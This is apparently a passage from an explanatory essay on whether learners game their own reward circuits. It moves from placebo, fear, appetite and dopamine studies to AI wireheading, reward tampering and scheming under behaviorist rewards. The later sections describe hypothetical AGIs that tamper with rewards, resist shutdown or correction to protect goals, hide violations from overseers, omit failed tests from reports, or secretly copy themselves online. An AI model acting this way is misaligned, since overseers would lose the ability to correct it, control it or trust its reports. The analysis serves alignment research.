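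Other analyses suggest that expectation sometimes affects lower levels of pain processing. In *Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data*, Zunhammer, Spisák and colleagues (2021) examined the whole brain in the same 603 people and found small drops in activity, under 0.2 standard deviations, in several areas that respond to pain. People who reported more relief tended to have larger drops, including in the thalamus, which relays signals from the body. The drops could reflect weaker pain signals or a changed evaluation of them, and the scans can't distinguish the two.

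The effect of a forecast may depend on how it was formed. Spisak, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates*, reanalysed 409 of these people. Some had only been told that the treatment worked, while others had also gone through conditioning, in which experimenters secretly turned down the heat so that the treatment seemed to work. Relief averaged 9.2 points with words alone and 12.2 with conditioning, but adjusting for age, sex and other differences cut the gap to 1.3 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Relief also correlated more strongly with a fall in the pain signature after conditioning (0.19, against 0.10 with words alone). Both correlations are weak, and different laboratories ran the two kinds of study. Still, the differences are in the direction Byrnes's circuit would suggest, since real relief trains a forecast in a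 way that words don't.

### When the relief never comes

After conditioning, experimenters return the heat to its ordinary level, so every further trial contradicts the forecast. The effect on pain should then fade.

The effect of expectation on pain fades slowly, if at all. Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Nocebo effects are stronger and more persistent than placebo effects*, taught 104 people that one cue meant milder pain and another meant worse pain. (A nocebo effect is harm caused by a bad expectation.) They then applied the same heat after every cue. The "milder" cue lowered pain ratings by 4.2 points out of 100 that day and by 4.6 a week later. The "worse" cue raised them by 11.3 points and then by 8.9. At the second session, people said they expected less relief from the "milder" cue than before, but they reported just as much relief.

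These figures give an estimate of how much weight a forecast gets. During training, people had rated the milder heat 23 points lower than the ordinary heat and the stronger heat 33 points higher. If they kept forecasting those levels, the later effects were 18% of the forecast relief and 34% of the forecast harm. In Byrnes's circuit, the weight on ground truth would then be about 0.82 for forecasts of relief and 0.66 for forecasts of harm. The estimate is rough because it treats a rating as if it were the module's signal.

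*Differential neural activity predicts the long-term stability of the effects* (Wolf, Wittkamp and Rose, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 41 people, in which cues shifted pain by an average of 6.4 points on the first day and 5.0 a week later. The shift had shrunk to 4.1 points by the end of the first session but was back at 6.3 when the second began, so a week without testing had undone some of the correction.

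One reason for this persistence is that a forecast can distort the evidence against it. Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*, showed 111 people patterns of dots that supposedly gave earlier participants' ratings. The dots were random and unrelated to the heat that followed, but they still raised or lowered the pain people reported. The effect had shrunk only modestly after three days and up to 72 trials.

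In Byrnes's circuit, a partial override slows correction in the same way. If the pain a person feels is half forecast and half sensor reading, and the learning rate is 0.2, ten contradictory trials leave 35% of a false forecast, compared with 11% if the forecast didn't affect the pain. The forecast would still disappear eventually if people learned equally from every trial, but Yazdanpanah and colleagues also found that people learned more from trials that agreed with the cue than from trials that contradicted it. Because pain varies from one trial to the next, some trials will always seem to agree, and these can sustain a false forecast indefinitely.

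They built on an earlier experiment, which *Hacking the Predictive Mind* also describes. People learned to link abstract shapes with drawings of thermometers and then received identical heat after every shape. The shapes changed how much pain people reported and, according to Yazdanpanah and colleagues, also changed bodily responses and the neurologic pain signature. Learned expectations can therefore sometimes change the signature. This is the most worrying of the pain results for Byrnes's circuit, because the correction mechanism depends on a ground truth that the assessors can't influence.

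Lasting relief is not always evidence of such a loop. *Placebo hypoalgesia induced by operant conditioning* reports relief that did not wear off during testing, but the control groups' pain ratings also fell over the same trials, so some of the decline in pain may have been habituation.

### Fear

A rat that has learned to fear a tone that preceded a shock will gradually stop freezing if the tone keeps coming without the shock. Psychologists call this extinction. On the standard account, the rat keeps the fear memory, but part of its prefrontal cortex learns to activate inhibitory cells in the amygdala, which suppress the fear. The fear can return after a few weeks, in a different cage, or after a single unexpected shock, much as the pain cues recovered their strength over a week.

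However, extinction is weak evidence about innate signals. The rat learned to fear the tone, so in Byrnes's terms one learned forecast is suppressing another. Extinction also requires the rat to actually hear the tone without being shocked, and nothing suggests that it could get the same result by thinking.

An experiment on mice comes closer. In *Overwriting an instinct*, Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025) studied how mice learn to stop fleeing from visual threats they fear from birth, such as the expanding dark shape that sets off the escape circuit in the brainstem. To learn this, the mice needed certain higher visual areas of the cortex, which send signals to the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that also gets input directly from the eye. After the mice had learned, they no longer needed those cortical areas. Mederos and colleagues report that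 the learned behaviour relied on changes in the nucleus itself, whose cells now inhibited the escape.

So a learning region had changed how an innate circuit responds, and the change lasted after the learning region was no longer involved. This is evidence against a clean division between a part that learns and a part that doesn't, but it is weaker evidence of gaming. According to The Transmitter's *Subthalamic plasticity helps mice squelch innate fear responses*, the mice learned that a perceived threat was not dangerous, which was true in the laboratory.

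### Appetite

The best-known study of expectation and appetite concerns ghrelin, a stomach hormone that stimulates hunger and normally falls after a meal. In *Mind Over Milkshakes*, Crum, Corbin and colleagues (2011) gave 46 people the same 380-calorie shake on two occasions, labelled once as an indulgent 620-calorie shake and once as a sensible 140-calorie one. Ghrelin fell more steeply after the "indulgent" shake. It had also risen more while people were expecting that shake, according to the summary in *Effects of Placebo Interventions on Subjective and Objective Markers of Appetite*. The last blood sample was taken 90 minutes into the session, so the study can't show whether ghrelin rebounded once the body had registered how few calories it had received.

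A later attempt by Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2022), *The Power of Suggestion*, did not reproduce the effect. They served 50 people a 380-calorie breakfast of granola and yogurt, labelled as 500 or 250 calories. In the 38 people with complete ghrelin results, the label made no significant difference to ghrelin or to two other gut hormones. People did feel fuller after the "indulgent" breakfast, by 7 points out of 100, but this was the only significant result in 15 comparisons (five appetite scales over three intervals), so it could be luck. Crum and colleagues had found the reverse, a change in ghrelin but none in reported hunger. The labels were also closer together in calories than those in the milkshake study, which might have weakened any effect. So far, only one small experiment supports the claim that a label can change ghrelin.

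The evidence from hunger neurons is stronger. AgRP neurons, in the hypothalamus, drive an animal to eat and become more active when it is short of energy. *Sense of Smell as the Central Driver of Pavlovian Appetite Behavior* describes a 2015 experiment in which Chen and colleagues recorded these neurons in awake mice, using light carried through an optical fibre. Detecting food was enough to reset the neurons, well before the mouse had eaten any. The food's appeal and energy content also affected the response. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking*, a study from the same year that used electrodes, also found changes within seconds or minutes of food cues, as well as a slow drift over the day.

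Su, Alhadeff and Betley reported in 2017 that a calorie-free gel quieted the neurons only briefly, while a gel with calories kept them quiet. A well-corrected forecast should behave this way, as in Byrnes's enzyme example.

In all of these experiments the mice could see, smell or taste something. Nobody has shown that a mouse can quiet its hunger neurons by remembering food.

### Reward

If an animal could raise its own reward signal at will, it would have little reason to do anything else. Several experiments have partly tested whether this kind of control is possible.

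Foo and colleagues (2021) measured dopamine in the cortex of mice, where it rises spontaneously in brief impulses about once every 100 seconds. They gave a mouse a treat whenever its dopamine rose far enough. By the second daily session, the mice were producing larger and more frequent impulses, and doing so before the treat arrived. When the treats stopped, the change reversed.

The reversal suggests that the impulses were not rewarding enough in themselves for the mice to carry on without treats. The mice may have been thinking about the treat, in which case the dopamine was a by-product of correctly predicting it. But dopamine may also have a different function in the cortex than in the striatum, where it reinforces movements. *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* reports that natural rises in striatal dopamine changed which movements mice made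 next while they explored without any reward. A model that chose movements to maximise dopamine reproduced their behaviour. In that model, dopamine also makes the next choice more variable, which would work against repeating one movement forever.

People can learn some control over the dopamine midbrain, which includes the ventral tegmental area. In a 2016 experiment by MacInnes and colleagues, untrained volunteers who tried to motivate themselves did not reliably activate this area. After practising with a live display of its activity, they could do so without the display, but people who had practised with a false display could not. *Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation* notes that such training works through mental imagery, and that evidence is mixed on whether the skill lasts without feedback. *Mechanisms of brain self-regulation*,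 a 2024 review of such training, reports that results vary greatly between people and that the training sometimes fails outright.

A 2025 controlled trial suggests that learning to control midbrain activity may have little effect. In *Real-Time fMRI Neurofeedback Modulation of Dopaminergic Midbrain Activity in Young Adults*, people at risk of internet gaming addiction learned to lower their midbrain activity. They did this better than a group given sham feedback (p = 0.02), but the difference in their response to gaming cues afterwards fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Cravings fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The scanner also measures blood flow, which is only an indirect guide to dopamine release.

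Meditators describe something closer to reward on demand. They report intense joy with no outside cause during the jhanas, a series of deep concentration states in Buddhist practice. Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues (2013), in *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation*, recorded brain activity in an experienced meditator entering these states. Activity changed promptly in 11 brain regions, and the joy coincided with activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system. Because the study had only one subject, it shows at most that one person can do this. A 2024 follow-up, *Within‑subject reliability of brain networks during advanced meditation*, scanned one practitioner 27 times over five days to test whether the measurements were repeatable. Several large brain networks behaved consistently, but the study did not test whether the joy came from the reward system.

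Direct stimulation has much stronger effects. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats and let them switch on the current with a lever, and some rats pressed it hundreds of times an hour. Modern versions use laser light to activate only dopamine neurons. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, found that mice readily learned to press for the laser and, unlike mice working for food, did not slow down as they became sated. When each pulse required more presses, the mice adjusted their rate, as if to keep the stimulation at a certain level rather than get as much as possible. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* cites work in which some mice kept pressing even when the light came with a foot shock.

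The mice didn't need to know what the lever did to their brains. In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, a particular spontaneous movement triggered the stimulation. At first the mice repeated similar movements and whatever they had done a few seconds before the stimulation, and with more pairings they narrowed this down to the right movement. Through ordinary reward learning, animals can evidently find a reliable way to trigger the signal when one exists, but imagination doesn't seem to be one for mice and most people.

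### Gaming or forecasting?

One interpretation of these results is that the cortex can game innate circuits within limits. Another is that the innate circuits evolved to use forecasts and are working correctly when they do.

The forecasting view explains the appetite results well. *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* places the response to food cues among the reactions that prepare the body for nutrients, such as the saliva and stomach juices that Pavlov observed. Food usually follows the smell of food, so preparing early is normally right. The forecasting view also fits Kunkel and colleagues' finding that extra pain was easier to produce than relief, even after allowing for the stronger training with the painful cue. They suggest that evolution favoured erring on the side of caution. A learner that drifted towards comfortable thoughts should instead find relief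 easier to produce.

The term "gaming" better fits cases where a forecast reduces learning from the evidence against it. Learning less from pain that contradicts a forecast based on a random pattern of dots has no obvious benefit for an animal. But a tendency to trust other people's reports could be useful overall and still mislead people in a laboratory where the reports are fake.

The larger problem is that most of these studies don't test gaming, because the experimenters supplied the false forecasts. Gaming would require the person's own learning to select forecasts because they are flattering. Foo's mice and the neurofeedback volunteers did learn to produce a signal, but they were working towards a treat or a display on a screen. The placebo studies do establish a weakness that a learner could exploit.

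An experiment could test this more directly by letting people choose which of two cues precedes each burn, while keeping the heat the same. If they came to prefer the comforting cue, and its effect grew as they kept choosing it, their learning would be selecting a false forecast because it is pleasant. Experimenters could also vary how often each cue is right. A circuit that uses forecasts properly should give more weight to a cue that is right nine times in ten than to one that is right half the time, whether the news is good or bad. A gamed circuit would give extra weight to good news that had proved unreliable.

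The two views are compatible. False forecasts can influence a circuit that evolved to use forecasts, and the size of the effect depends on how much weight the circuit gives forecasts and how hard the learner searches.

The weakness carries over to machines more readily than the limits do. Any module whose output depends partly on a learned estimate will respond to a false estimate, whether the module is made of neurons or code. The limits seem to come from features of animals, such as sensors in the skin and gut that keep sending signals, and mental imagery that most people control poorly, so a programmer would have to build equivalents.

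Pain is also a favourable case because, while the heat is on, the brain can compare its forecast with a reading from the skin. That may be why the forecast got only about a fifth to a third of the weight. A plan whose results are a month away provides no such reading, so an overly optimistic forecast would enter the reward at full weight, as the valence estimate did on the stairs.

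## Would a capable learner want to raise its own reward?

A learner could be able to raise its own reward without wanting to, just as plenty of adults could get cocaine but have never wanted any. In Byrnes's design, what the learner wants depends on which thoughts its assessors score highly, which in turn depends on what it was thinking when it received past rewards.

### Which thought gets the credit

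Credit assignment is how a learning system links a reward to the thoughts or actions that came before it. Under Byrnes's rule, the thought that is active when the correction arrives gets the credit, so when a spider interrupts a daydream, attention has to move to the spider before the assessors update.

Evolution seems to have adjusted the rule in places. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes a shock and to feel sick at a taste that precedes vomiting, but they don't learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes suggests that the nausea assessor takes input from taste areas of the cortex and none from hearing areas. Neurons in the taste cortex also stay in a special chemical state for hours after they fire, so the rule can credit them even though bad food takes a while to cause nausea.

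The order of events also matters, because an assessor that already predicts a reward correctly makes no error, so a second idea that predicts the same reward gains no credit. Psychologists call this blocking. In *AGI and Wireheading*, a discussion on the AI company Numenta's forum, Byrnes applies it to an AGI whose reward is proportional to the money it earns. The computer stores the reward as a number at some memory address. Every reward the AGI has had can be explained either by its earning money or by the number at that address being high. Once the AGI can change the number itself, these explanations lead to opposite conclusions about whether it should do so.

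Byrnes expects the AGI to learn about money long before it learns about its own memory. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that earning money has a valence of 0.4 and setting the stored number to its maximum gives 1. Suppose also that each experience closes half the gap between estimate and outcome.

| What has happened | Score of "earn money" | Score of "change the number" |
|---|---|---|
| The AGI has learned to earn money | 0.4 | No such idea yet |
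| It works out what the number does | 0.4 | 0 |
| It changes the number once by accident | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| It changes the number again | 0.4 | 0.75 |

In the second row, the AGI knows that changing the number would bring more reward than any sale. But money still predicts its rewards perfectly, so there is no error to learn from and its motives stay the same. One accident is enough to reverse the ranking, and Byrnes mentions a cosmic ray that flips a bit, a mistake, and curiosity. He also expects an AGI with access to its reward channel from the start to try it immediately and then do nothing else, so programmers would have to block that access until the AGI had learned to want other things.

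### A weak drive and a strong one

Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, where a system wants more reward, other things being equal, from a strong one, where it would do anything to get it. He roughly equates the drive in people with the desire to feel good, which almost everyone has but almost nobody puts above everything else.

The zero in the table is therefore too low. The thought "I'm about to feel wonderful" has come with reward many times before, so it makes even a drug that a person has never tried somewhat appealing. Byrnes expects that an AGI with a concept of its own reward would similarly acquire a weak drive to raise it, and he thinks designers would need special techniques to prevent this.

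Byrnes illustrates the difference with a parent, who would be horrified at the thought of neglecting their family for direct brain stimulation, the kind that keeps a rat pressing a lever for hours. Someone already addicted to the stimulation might be just as horrified at giving it up for a family, because both people judge by what past rewards have taught them. Byrnes has never taken cocaine, and imagining it leaves him almost indifferent, although he is sure it would cause intense feelings.

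Another participant in the forum discussion thought that parents refuse because society and evolution have taught them that addiction is harmful, and that an AGI would not have been taught this by either. Byrnes replied that the money example doesn't depend on such teaching. An AGI that wants money can foresee that it would stop earning if it changed the number, so it has a reason to leave the number alone.

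Byrnes calls a strong wireheading drive trivially easy to avoid, since the system only needs to have learned, at least once, to value something besides reward. This seems too optimistic. A competing desire gives the AGI a reason not to wirehead, but the desire may be too weak to prevent it. Byrnes also acknowledges that a system with a weak drive might modify itself to have a strong one.

One participant said a wireheading AGI would be no more dangerous than an addict. In Byrnes's view, that depends on whether the AGI can still think. Someone on an intense high can't plan, perhaps because the flood of dopamine interferes with thought, but an AGI might not have this weakness. It would then foresee that people will switch it off and repair the fault, and might secure its power supply first or build a second AI as a bodyguard. The participant answered that addicts hide their habit rather than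 imprison their relatives, and that wiping out humanity is far too much effort just to guard a switch. Byrnes compared the AGI to a chess player who is almost certain to win but still takes a pawn because it raises her chances from 99.999% to 99.9991%. His reply works for an AGI with a single goal, but one that also wanted other things would have better uses for the effort.

### Is reward the goal?

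Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a capable learner usually wouldn't aim to raise its own reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. At those moments the robot's network is dealing with rubbish, so each press strengthens its habits of spotting, grabbing and binning it. Later the robot learns what the button does. Pressing the button itself would train it to press again, but nothing in its history has given it a reason to want that. If it cares about tidying, it has a reason not to press the button, because the new habit would lead it to tidy less.

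Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. He argues that training need not produce such agents, because it selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as for reward itself. Many people had assumed that it must produce them because it selects for high reward. If the goal in a training maze is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as it favours agents that seek reward. Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the best possible policy for getting reward, but they assume that it tries everything, which would soon kill a real agent.

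Turner later added that the essay concerns "model-free" methods, whereas a brain-like AGI would plan. He had also guessed in a footnote that most people, unless very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. He didn't know how closely pleasure corresponds to reward in the brain. If they correspond closely and his guess is right, most people would behave like reward optimizers, at least in this choice.

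Varied training could also strengthen a learner's desire for reward. A thought about rubbish gets credit only when the task is tidying, whereas the thought "this will earn reward" can get credit in every task. Suppose an AGI trains on ten tasks, and each reward doubles the strength of the thoughts that led to it. Each task's own thought starts with a strength of 1, and the thought about reward starts at 0.001. After one round of all ten tasks, the task thoughts are each at 2 and the thought about reward is at about 1.02. After a second round, they are at 4 and it is at about 1,049. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very improbable. The doubling example leaves out blocking, which would slow the growth once the task thoughts predicted reward well.

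*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) comes to the opposite conclusion from Turner. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the problem by imagining a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 representing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward.

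The agent has to learn from experience what its reward depends on. It could be the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera, and both explanations fit while nothing blocks the view. If a card showing a 1 fell in front of the camera, the agent would receive a reward of 1 whatever the box displayed, and only the second explanation would still fit. No experience could refute the second explanation, because the agent's only evidence about its reward is the reward it receives.

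Even a slight suspicion that its reward comes from the camera might be enough to make the agent act. Suppose honest work would bring the box to 0.6. Putting a card in front of the camera takes some effort away from the work, so the box reaches only 0.58, but the camera reads 1. If the agent sees a 10% chance that its reward is what the camera reads rather than the number on the box, it expects 0.9 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.622 from using the card, which is more than 0.6. It would then want to stop anyone from removing the card. In *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the University of Oxford's summary of the work, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

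The two sides disagree about what an agent does with its knowledge of reward. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that learns its goal by treating reward as evidence of what it should pursue, and plans to get as much of that as it can. Turner argues that a trained agent need not use reward this way. In Turner's view, training has already given the agent things to want, and it can understand exactly where reward comes from without wanting it. One critic of Cohen's argument gives the example of a monk who correctly predicts that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation and would change what he wants. He declines it for that reason.

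Programmers could build either kind of agent. A program that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward satisfies Cohen's premise by design. Today's language models are harder to classify. Turner has since acknowledged that they have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one by itself. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems that routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected answers to a test directly into a program, and calls the pattern "still somewhat incoherent". Such an AI might be pursuing reward, a passing test, or approval. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that motives close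 to reward-seeking may be at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks.

### Judging the future by present values

In 2011 the researcher Daniel Dewey described agents that would have no reason to tamper with a reward signal. An ordinary reward-maximising planner chooses the plan a with the highest

E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … | a]

where the r's are the rewards it predicts it will receive. Dewey's agent chooses the plan with the highest

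E[U(h) | a]

where h is the future history of its actions and observations, and U is the function it uses to judge histories now. Suppose that honest work would earn the money-making AGI $100, and that it could instead set its stored reward to a million and earn nothing. The reward-maximising planner compares 100 with 1,000,000 and tampers. Dewey's agent, if its U counts money, compares 100 with 0 and goes to work. Rewriting U wouldn't help it either, since it judges the rewriting with the old U.

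*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) develops a similar principle, under which an agent evaluates future outcomes with its current reward function. This removes the agent's motive to change the function, but not its motive to feed the function false inputs. For example, if the function scores what the agent's camera shows, the agent could still be satisfied with a picture of money.

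Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would be closer to Dewey's agent than to a reward-maximising planner, because its assessors score each plan with their present settings. The learner may know that a plan would bring more reward than its score indicates, but that knowledge doesn't correct the score.

Unlike Dewey's U, the assessors keep learning. *Two notions of a goal* points out that if an agent never stops learning, its goals are reshaped as it acts on them. Even if Turner's robot refuses the button today, later training may still change what it wants.

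That change can happen without any plan to get reward. Byrnes imagines an AI that finds it rewarding to watch films of happy people and starts making its own. While it experiments with the editing software, a strange texture happens to score higher because of a flaw in the classifier that issues the reward. The AI now likes that texture and builds on it in its next experiments. It always aims at what it currently values, but small accidents like this keep shifting those values towards whatever the reward function scores too highly.

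### Protecting a goal

An agent that judges the future by its present values also has a reason to keep those values, like the AGI that would trick its programmer so that it could keep seeking a cure for cancer. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope remarked that the rubbish robot would probably want control of its button so that nobody could use it to change the robot's values. The robot might lock the button away and never press it, so a designer who watched only for attempts to collect reward would miss this behavior.

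An AGI with access to its own code could even switch off the learning that updates its assessors, which would lock in whatever it wanted at the time. Wanting to preserve its goals would lead it to avoid wireheading, but also to resist correction. Designers can't prevent that resistance while keeping the aversion to wireheading just by improving the AGI's foresight.

A system that keeps learning might be unable to guard a goal completely. Byrnes points out that people accept uncontrolled changes to their brains all the time. He would read a book in favour of nihilism because his book club chose it, even though it might make him stop caring about his family. He would hesitate far more to use a machine for editing his own brain. If he dared to use it, he would try to become more considerate rather than turn his pleasure up to the maximum.

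### Rewarding only what people can see

Designers might try to avoid these problems by basing reward entirely on behavior. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an AI's visible actions and the state of the world. Examples include the score in a video game and the rating that people or a trained model give a chatbot's answer. He argues that such rewards eventually produce scheming, in which the AI acts cooperative while looking for a chance to escape control or do something very harmful.

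His argument again depends on the violations that overseers miss. Suppose they catch 90% of an AGI's violations. A violation they catch scores −1, and one they miss scores 0.3 because cheating helped with the task. An assessor that treats all violations alike learns an average of −0.87, so the AGI seems averse to violations in general. But its world-model keeps improving, and in time it can tell which violations the overseers will catch. The assessor then learns −1 for those and 0.3 for the rest.

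Honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave that lead to punishment, would catch the AGI more often but wouldn't change this pattern. Byrnes compares the AGI to a prisoner whose guards have caught and punished him several times for trying to escape. If a riot later leaves the front door open and a bus is waiting outside, he will get on the bus. The punishments taught him which attempts fail, but he still wants to leave.

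Byrnes's worst case is an AGI that would secretly copy itself onto the internet, where the copy could gather money and power. Such a copy would help with almost any goal, from winning video games to writing a good scientific paper. He grants that the strategy's usefulness doesn't prove that training will lead to it.

A reader of the post objected that rewards cover only what an AI did over some limited period, so the AI should want to seek power secretly only if doing so increases its reward within that period. Byrnes replied that people's plans aren't limited in this way. His ten-year-old son, for example, has a 30-year career plan. The reader also said that AI overseers don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the learner can't systematically exploit them. Byrnes accepted part of this and rewrote a passage, but said his claim was about what the AGI would want to do. He gave the example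 of a child who enjoys climbing trees and may sincerely want to climb Everest. It's easy to stop the child from going but hard to stop him from wanting to.

### The optimist's reply

Earlier in 2025, Byrnes had published an argument with himself, in which an optimist and a pessimist debate whether behaviorist rewards lead to scheming. When he began, he didn't know which side would win.

The optimist's best example is a person with a hidden device in his brain's reward system. An experimenter behind a one-way mirror activates it whenever he looks at wispy clouds, so he comes to like looking at them. When the experimenter steps out and explains, the person doesn't immediately stop liking clouds and grab the controls. Designers could reward an AGI in a similar way by pausing it after it sends an email, having people grade the email, and delivering the reward directly to its virtual brain before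 it resumes. The AGI would find sending a good email satisfying, without ever seeing a button or a frown that it could learn to care about.

The optimist accepts that the AGI will eventually form an idea of how people grade it. That idea could be of the verdict the grading process gives as it works now, or of whatever verdict comes out, even after tampering. Both predict every past reward, but only an AGI that cares about the second would want to force people to approve. The AGI could also avoid experiences that might corrupt it, as people avoid cigarettes.

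The pessimist argues that the rewards themselves are unreliable. If people reward an AGI for saying something it believes, sooner or later it will say something it only 95% believes and get the same reward, then something it 90% believes. Because the reward depends only on what the AGI says, nothing stops it from saying things it believes less and less. The AGI also can't learn the rules without sometimes breaking them, and people will miss some of those violations. Its wish to protect its values doesn't help if those values were never good.

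Byrnes ended up siding with the pessimist, though the pessimist and the optimist had both conceded points. The pessimist first predicted that the AGI would want reward for its own sake, but later made the weaker claim that it might dislike only the cheating that people could notice. The difference matters little to the overseers. The optimist's hidden grading removes one tempting target, the button, but doesn't fix mistakes in the grades. It is less certain whether small undetected lies would grow into a wish to escape, because that depends on how the AGI generalises, and nobody has trained one.

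### A reward that reads thoughts

Reward could instead depend partly on what the AGI is thinking. Byrnes believes human social drives work this way, which is why a person can feel ashamed of a lie that nobody will discover. An assessor trained to recognise deception could lower the valence of a secret plan before the AGI acted on it, even if no overseer would have noticed the plan.

A drawback of basing reward on an AGI's thoughts is that the learner produces the evidence it is judged on. An AGI that thinks of leaving a failed test out of its report as "keeping the report short" may avoid the penalty, and training will reinforce that way of thinking if it scores better. A reader of *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* objected that an AGI can also get away with breaking the rules by faking the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed, noting that curiosity, which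 also rewards something inside the AI, does nothing to stop scheming.

The reader still thought such rewards were an improvement, since the AGI would have to get past two checks. If people miss one violation in ten and the assessor independently misses one in ten, only one in a hundred goes unpunished, but training would still reinforce that one. Another reader suggested studying the trade-off in small artificial settings, for instance with a coding agent that sometimes sees the tests its program has to pass. Researchers could penalise different patterns in the agent's internal activity and measure how quickly it learned to cheat under each penalty.

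## Which limits on reading and writing could protect the assessors?

A learner can edit its assessors only if it can write to them, so designers could try to prevent it from doing so. Operating systems protect programs this way, letting each one read some parts of memory and write to fewer. The parts of a brain-like AGI have to exchange signals to work, so its designers would have to decide, for each pair of parts, whether each may read or change the other.

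### Who can reach what

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has proposed a design that resembles Byrnes's but divides this access differently. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes a machine with a perception module, a world model, an actor that proposes actions, and a cost module that measures discomfort. The cost module adds two numbers. One is the "intrinsic cost", a hard-wired measure of things like pain and hunger. The other comes from a critic, which learns to predict the intrinsic cost of future states. Another module, the configurator, adjusts all the others to suit the task.

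In the table, LeCun's intrinsic cost corresponds to the steering module, his critic to the assessors, and the rest of his design to the learner.

| Pair | Byrnes's design | LeCun's design |
|---|---|---|
| Learner and assessors | Assessors read thoughts. The learner cannot write to their settings. | The critic reads perceived and predicted states. The actor reads the critic's gradients, and the configurator can adjust the critic. |
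| Learner and steering module | The module's verdicts train the learner. The learner cannot write to the module's rules. | The intrinsic cost reads the same states as the critic. The actor reads its gradients, and the configurator sets the weights of its parts. |
| Assessors and steering module | The module reads the scorecard and sends back corrections. | The critic learns from stored values of the intrinsic cost, which does not read the critic. |
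| Programmers and learner | Programmers can read and write everything but can interpret little of it. The learner can influence them by what it says and does. | The same |
| Programmers and assessors | Programmers choose what the assessors predict, read the scorecard and can edit the settings. | Programmers could do the same with the critic. |
| Programmers and steering module | Programmers write the rules and can change them while the AGI runs. | Programmers write the costs, which must then stay fixed. |

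These are the permissions that the designers intend. A capable learner might find others.

### Fixed costs with adjustable weights

LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside interference may change the intrinsic cost, because otherwise the machine's behaviour could collapse or drift. But his formula for the total cost of a state s is

C(s) = Σ uᵢICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼTCⱼ(s)

where the ICs are the fixed costs, the TCs are the critic's learned costs, and the machine tries to keep C low. The configurator sets the weights u and v. It can't change how the machine measures pain, but it can change how much pain counts.

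Suppose a robot is comparing two plans. The careful plan has a fixed cost of 0 for hurting people and 0.6 for using energy. The hurried plan has costs of 0.9 and 0.1. If both weights are 1, the robot picks the careful plan because its total cost is lower, 0.6 against 1.0. If the configurator lowers the weight on hurting people to 0.2, the robot picks the hurried plan, 0.28 against 0.6, even though both fixed costs are still as the programmers wrote them.

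LeCun wants adjustable weights so that the machine can concentrate on different subgoals at different times. But he thinks more complex adjustments could make the basic drives hard to control, including any that serve as safety guardrails. He therefore suggests simple reweighting for the fixed costs and keeps the more flexible adjustments for the critic. Even simple reweighting can disable a guardrail if the weight can fall close to zero. Programmers could set a minimum weight, and in the robot's case any minimum above 0.56 would keep the careful plan ahead.

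How the configurator would learn to choose weights is an open question, and LeCun calls this module the most mysterious part of his proposal. If it learned by reducing the total cost, it could succeed by setting the weight of every unpleasant cost to zero. LeCun doesn't propose that training rule, but a designer would need to find another.

Gradients provide a second way to game the cost. Every module in LeCun's design can pass gradients back to the modules that feed it, so gradients from the cost can reach perception. Unless the designers block them there, training could lower the cost by making perception stop detecting that someone is in pain.

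### What a frozen module can still get wrong

Byrnes objected that freezing the module's contents would not fix the AI's motives in place. LeCun suggests costs that make the machine enjoy company and praise and dislike human pain, but gives no code for them. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) guessed at how engineers might build them. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether a nearby human is in pain. The engineers would train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost.

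The frozen network could misjudge scenes unlike any that people had rated, and the critic could misjudge plans unlike anything in its experience. The AI would also choose which scenes to create and which plans to consider. When Byrnes's imaginary film-making AI found a texture that its classifier overrated, it changed only the film, so a ban on writing to the classifier would have made no difference.

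An unchangeable module would also preserve any bad drives it contained. Byrnes argues that hunger, pain and curiosity each give an AI a reason to seek power. For example, a robot that dislikes a low battery has a reason to get into a position where it can recharge without asking anyone.

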